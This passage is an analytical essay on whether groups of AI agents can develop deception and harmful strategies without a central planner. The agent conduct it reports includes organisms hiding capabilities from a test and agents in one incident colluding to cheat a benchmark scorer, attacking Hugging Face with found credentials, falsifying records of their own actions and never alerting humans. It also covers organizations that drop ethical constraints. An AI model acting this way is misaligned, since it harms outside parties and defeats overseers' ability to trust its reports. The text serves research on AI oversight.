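Mutation produced the variation in this experiment, and the test selected among the mutants by deleting those that showed their improved copying rates and leaving those that did not. Neither the programs nor the system around them had a goal of deceiving Ofria. The surviving mutants concealed their copying rates only in effect, but that effect is what matters to someone who relies on the test.

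The story shows that concealment without a planner is possible, but not how often it happens. It is about a single research project, and Lehman and colleagues selected their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising. Another story in the collection suggests that a test's regularities matter a great deal. Researchers had always alternated food and poison, so some evolving neural networks that seemed to have learned which foods were poisonous had learned only to alternate between eating and not eating. Putting the items in random order solved the problem in that case.

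Something similar could happen in the earlier example of a program that varies the rules at fifty battery plants. Suppose inspectors always came on the first Monday of a quarter and stopped any line where agents were redesigning batteries on their own. Some plants would happen to schedule this work later in the week and lose less time to stoppages, so the program would copy their schedules to the other plants. Eventually, every plant might pass every inspection without any agent knowing why the work was scheduled when it was.

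### An inspector nobody has met before

Selection can adapt behaviour only to tests that have already affected which variants survive. If the inspectors unexpectedly came on a Thursday, the plants would keep redesigning batteries in front of them. The firm would need more inspections and more plants with different schedules before a new way of hiding the work could spread. Ofria's programs adapted to his second test in much the same way, over generations.

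Deliberate deception can work the first time an agent faces a new type of inspection. A production agent that hears about the inspection can predict what the inspectors will look for, what they will do if they find it, and what might mislead them. It can then change its behaviour before the first visit. This is much more demanding and requires some kind of planning, although uptime may be the planner's only objective.

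A tester could distinguish a schedule that developed through selection from one based on a prediction about the inspectors by announcing a type of inspection that the firm has never experienced. The tester would tell half of the plants that a high capability score leads to a shutdown, and the other half that the score has no consequences. A schedule that developed through selection would be the same in both groups. If the agents performed worse only where they expected a shutdown, they would be using a prediction about the inspectors. With language models, the inspection would also have to be unusual, because the models have read about many ordinary ones.

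Selection can produce methods that work against many observers, which blurs the distinction. A program that does a task half the time has a reasonable chance of passing almost any single test that checks for that task. An agent might also have learned a general habit of doing less when watched. A tester would therefore need to try several unfamiliar inspections, including some in which hiding a capability would be a disadvantage. In those, a deliberate deceiver would show what it could do, while an agent with a fixed habit would keep hiding it.

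Even deliberately hiding capabilities from outsiders does not necessarily require a planner that models the whole objective. It would require one if disclosure hurt the firm without lowering any agent's score. For example, regulators might respond to a high capability test result by barring the firm from expanding next year but not restricting its current production. The production agent would lose no uptime, the compliance agent would still file on time, and the testing agent would have every reason to report the result accurately.

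Keeping a false story consistent also requires coordination, because inspectors can compare production's logs with electricity bills, testing's measurements and compliance's reports. If production hides its work but the other agents keep accurate records, the differences may expose it. Soviet managers dealt with a similar problem by sharing the gains from meeting the plan with their management teams, which gave those teams a reason to protect each other. At the battery maker, a shared bonus for avoiding stoppages could give several agents a reason to conceal the redesign work, even if none of them had a target for the firm's profit.

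## What groups of AI agents have done so far

Factory managers and lobbyists are only a rough guide to AI agents, which may help each other more readily than people do, or lose track of a goal more easily. Some direct evidence comes from groups of agents built on language models. If one agent in a group knew the overall goal, any new strategy may have come from that agent, so the group's results would not refute the claim that new strategies require a planner that models the whole objective.

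### The same brief for one agent or a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with AI organizations on 12 tasks. In an AI organization, agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

In ten of the tasks, the agents act as a consultancy. A client asks for a business proposal, and agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern discuss it by email before a communication director writes it up. The researchers based each request on a case in which American authorities had taken action against a company. One request comes from a regional bank that wants a larger market and higher profit margins. It is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which authorities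 had accused of pursuing the same aims through discriminatory lending.

A software team did the other two tasks. One was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles to get as many views as possible, using data in which misinformation tends to attract more views. The other was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases.

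Each result received a business score and an "ethics" score. For the consultancy, the ethics score measured how well a proposal fitted the behaviour specification that Anthropic publishes for its models. For the software, it depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations averaged higher business scores and lower ethics scores than single agents.

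A language model had graded the consultancy proposals, so the researchers checked its grades by asking crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from organizations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations' proposals averaged 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72. These ratings reflect the crowdworkers' ordinary moral judgment rather than expertise in ethics or law.

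Refusals explain part of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and organizations. A single agent that refused to write a proposal got a perfect ethics score and a low business score. In an organization, the other agents stopped emailing an agent that refused and finished the proposal without it. When Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, the gap fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point ethics scale.

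### More options and fewer constraints

The sepsis task gives the most direct evidence on whether a divided group can only repeat familiar strategies. In 24 of 50 runs, single agents used zero-shot prompting, where their program asked a language model to judge each patient without showing it any examples. The organizations tried a wider range of methods. In 16 of their 50 runs, they used few-shot prompting, which gives the model a few solved cases first. They also found most of the cheapest solutions, but those solutions missed the most sepsis cases.

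This is evidence against the view that division of labour narrows an organization to one stock method. It is weaker evidence of creativity, because few-shot prompting is a standard technique that any of these models could describe. Some organizations also had several agents attempt the same task in different ways, so their variety may have come more from parallel search than from dividing the work. On the news task, the organizations were no more varied than the single agents. The organizations relied on a language model alone to choose articles in 37 of 50 runs, while the single agents combined a model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50.

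The researchers read transcripts to find out why the organizations behaved worse. A manager agent splits the task into parts and writes instructions for each one. If the manager leaves out a constraint, the agents doing the work tend to ignore it, and in these tasks the manager left out the ethical constraint. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches did their work without considering ethics. An agent working alone was given the whole problem and always discussed ethics.

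Something similar could happen at the battery maker. Suppose the owners ask a manager agent to reduce the cost of solvents without exposing workers to more fumes. The manager tells the procurement agent to find the cheapest solvent and the production agent to run the ventilation as little as possible. It doesn't mention the workers to either agent. The workers then breathe more fumes, even though both agents did what the manager asked.

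Warnings also failed to spread. When consultancy agents raised ethical concerns by email, colleagues working on narrow tasks did not reply and then left those agents out of later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a way to maximize misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without pointing out the conflict.

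According to the argument for planners, seeing the whole objective helps an agent find new strategies. In this experiment, seeing the whole problem also gave agents a reason to reject strategies, and organizations reached some solutions because the agents doing the work did not see it. An auditor who found that no agent saw the whole problem would therefore have some reason to expect more harmful behaviour, even if the strategies were familiar.

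### How much the structure and the model mattered

Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 different consultancies. They varied the structure (hierarchical, flat, random, or hub-and-spoke, where a central agent connects the others), the number of agents from 3 to 16, the mix of roles, and who could email whom. These choices had little effect on the gap, though hierarchies and hub-and-spoke organizations scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The researchers told some agents to ignore ethics, and consultancies with fewer of these agents had higher ethics scores and lower business scores.

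Consultancies organized as a hierarchy or a hub, which have an obvious place for a planner, did slightly worse than flat ones. If central planning made proposals effective, the hierarchies and hubs should have done better. This is only weak evidence against the claim about planners, because even a flat consultancy had a communication director who assembled the final proposal.

The choice of model made a much bigger difference. The table shows the organizations' estimated score minus the single agents' score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and the later Opus 4.5.

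| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between organizations and single agents nearly closed in two of the three settings, and the organizations' business advantage nearly disappeared with it. This suggests that the Opus 4.1 organizations did better business mainly because they did things a single agent would not, and less because they had better ideas. On the news task, single agents and organizations both became more cautious by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so the gap stayed the same.

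The gap was mostly absent in OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group. Agents built on GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so a single agent usually got better business results than an organization of agents. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may differ.

In every organization, some agent received the full brief. The software team's project manager read the complete requirements before dividing them up, and in the consultancy an agent that had the client's request wrote a first proposal for others to improve. The experiment therefore can't show what a group would do if no agent was given the overall goal. It also didn't measure power-seeking. A proposal could score well by cutting costs or creating value, whether or not it gave the client more control over suppliers or regulators. Nobody carried out the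 proposals.

### A message board that nobody planned

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an unrelated test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

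OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a particular program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told to use only that flaw and that it would fail if it used another method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other. Nobody gave them a common goal or assigned them roles.

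The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which made many of the tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software repository they all used. On 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for help. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July.

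The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got it. They wanted a way to cheat that would pass this check and work for everyone. They tried to alter the programs they were supposed to attack, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have carried it out mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

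### From one agent's question to a group attack

No single agent planned the whole attack. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login credentials. A second agent found some the next day and posted them. Early on 11 July, the second agent also discovered a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and a third reproduced the discovery and shared it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. That afternoon, another agent gained deeper access and began assigning work to the others.

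The board made this possible by preserving each result until another agent could use it, much as an evolutionary search preserves stepping stones. Unlike the digital organisms that evolved a complex function, these agents received no reward for the intermediate steps. They kept a result because they expected it to be useful, so they were planning as well as searching.

The investigators took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and used an AI model to classify their reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

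| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most of the agents joined because they saw a benefit for themselves or for the group, and only a quarter because of an assignment or the division of labour. This fits the argument that agents with separate tasks will cooperate on subgoals that are useful to nearly all of them. But this is an easy case for that argument, because the agents had very similar tasks and expected the same scorer, and about 95 per cent of them were copies of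 one internal research model.

### Coordinators that nobody appointed

Some agents directed others. The most active organizer before the attack had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget. It read that agent's notes, compared several ways to fool the scorer, and assigned them to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

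This organizer had much of what a planner needs: a goal that the group shared, some knowledge of what might achieve it, and a way to compare approaches. Nobody had designed it for that role, which is some evidence that pressure to find new strategies will produce a planner. But it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack. It doesn't seem to have made the search for Hugging Face credentials a priority, and it lost interest after the agents it had assigned found no link between Hugging Face and the programs they were supposed to break into.

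The strategy that took over the board therefore did not depend on the agent that had planned most broadly until then. Other coordinators, including the agent that had gained deeper access, became important once the attack was under way. They may have made it larger and faster, but hundreds of agents had already moved to it. The evidence fits local planners better than a planner for the whole group, although the distinction is unclear when every agent can read the same messages and has much the same goal.

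The end of the incident does not show how much the coordinators mattered either. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. Activity on the board then fell sharply. Because so many ordinary agents also stopped, nobody can tell what losing the coordinators alone would have done.

### Steps that cost the agent taking them

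At the battery maker, procurement refused to buy the film supplier because production would have received the benefit. The agents on the board were often more generous, and some ran experiments that might ruin their own task because the results could help others cheat. For example, an agent normally could not learn how the scorer worked, because OpenAI shut the agent down once it had submitted its answer. Together, the agents found ways to get information about the scoring to the board after the submitting agent had stopped, which a lone agent could not have used.

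If agents in a firm behaved the same way, they could carry out a step in a strategy even if it benefited none of the units involved, and the firm would not have to change how it scores them. Procurement might spend $10 million on the supplier just because production asked. An auditor who looked only at the agents' targets would then underestimate what they could do together.

However, the sacrifices were often smaller than they seem. Many of these agents had already seen the hidden text and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. Others had nearly used up their budgets, and some agreed only after other agents pressured them. An OpenAI researcher also said the agents had learned during training to collaborate in certain situations. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how far this explains the agents' behaviour, so agents with different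 training might be less willing to help.

### A group can share a mistake

The agents spent days trying to defeat a transcript check that did not exist. They got the idea of the check from a paper about the benchmark. OpenAI's scorer never examined how an agent had obtained the hidden text, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had. The students in the wheel experiment had an incomplete theory that narrowed their search, while these agents had a false one that led them to attack an outside company they would otherwise have had less reason to approach.

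The agents also failed to restrain each other. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). But these concerns rarely changed the agents' behavior. One noted that its "task [was] impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. None tried to alert a human, and only a handful seem to have considered it.

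The evidence about concealment is similar. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small tests in which an agent successfully falsified the record of its actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. This matches the earlier example in which production misleads inspectors just to keep its line running.

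Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These AI readers made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, which may have made the group seem better coordinated or less deceptive than it was. The transcripts also come almost entirely from agents that found the board, so they can't show how often isolated agents would form such a group.

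### One agent and a forbidden shortcut

A group strategy has to begin with an agent willing to break a rule. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often single agents do this in ordinary office work. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that would make success easier. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of money, and the agent can either scale the service down and ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval.

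The study tested ten models on seven tasks under eight conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of these, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases, and three of the tasks for 85 per cent. Not every case was a violation, because the rules allowed the shortcut in two of the conditions.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points compared with the same tasks when the procedure worked. Telling the agent that success was critical made no comparable difference. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident similarly had tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way.

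Even a low rate can matter in a group. If each agent independently had a 5.1 per cent chance of taking a shortcut, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent in a group of five (1 − 0.949⁵) and 93 per cent in a group of fifty. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents are not independent, especially if they run on the same model. But on a shared message board, one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others within hours.

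The tendency can also change as developers train a model. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested successive versions of one small model on the same 76 prompts. An AI judge counted how many answers expressed ideas such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The rate was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned from example answers, and 38.2 per cent after it had then learned to prefer better answers to worse ones. In the last stage, when the model was rewarded for correct answers, the rate peaked early at 46.1 per cent and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. A second judge agreed with the first on only about 69 per cent of answers. The experiment measured what a single model wrote, so it reveals little about what an agent would do, but it does not support the idea that more training on rewards always produces more power-seeking.

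Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made their shortcuts available within a few steps, and the agent that took one had already been given the whole task. Their benchmark therefore measures willingness to use an opportunity, not the ability to assemble a strategy from the work of several units.

### Teams in which nobody has the overall goal

None of these researchers tested an organization whose agents have different targets and where no agent is given the overall goal. The Hugging Face incident comes closest, since nobody gave that group a goal. But almost every agent in it was trying to fool the same scorer, so the group's aim was nearly the same as each member's. In the battery maker example, this would be like all five agents trying to pass the same inspection.

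A purchase that raises long-run profit may make procurement's own results worse. The agents on the message board had no such conflict over what counted as success. They disagreed mostly about who should take the risks, and they could settle that by finding an agent that thought it had already failed.
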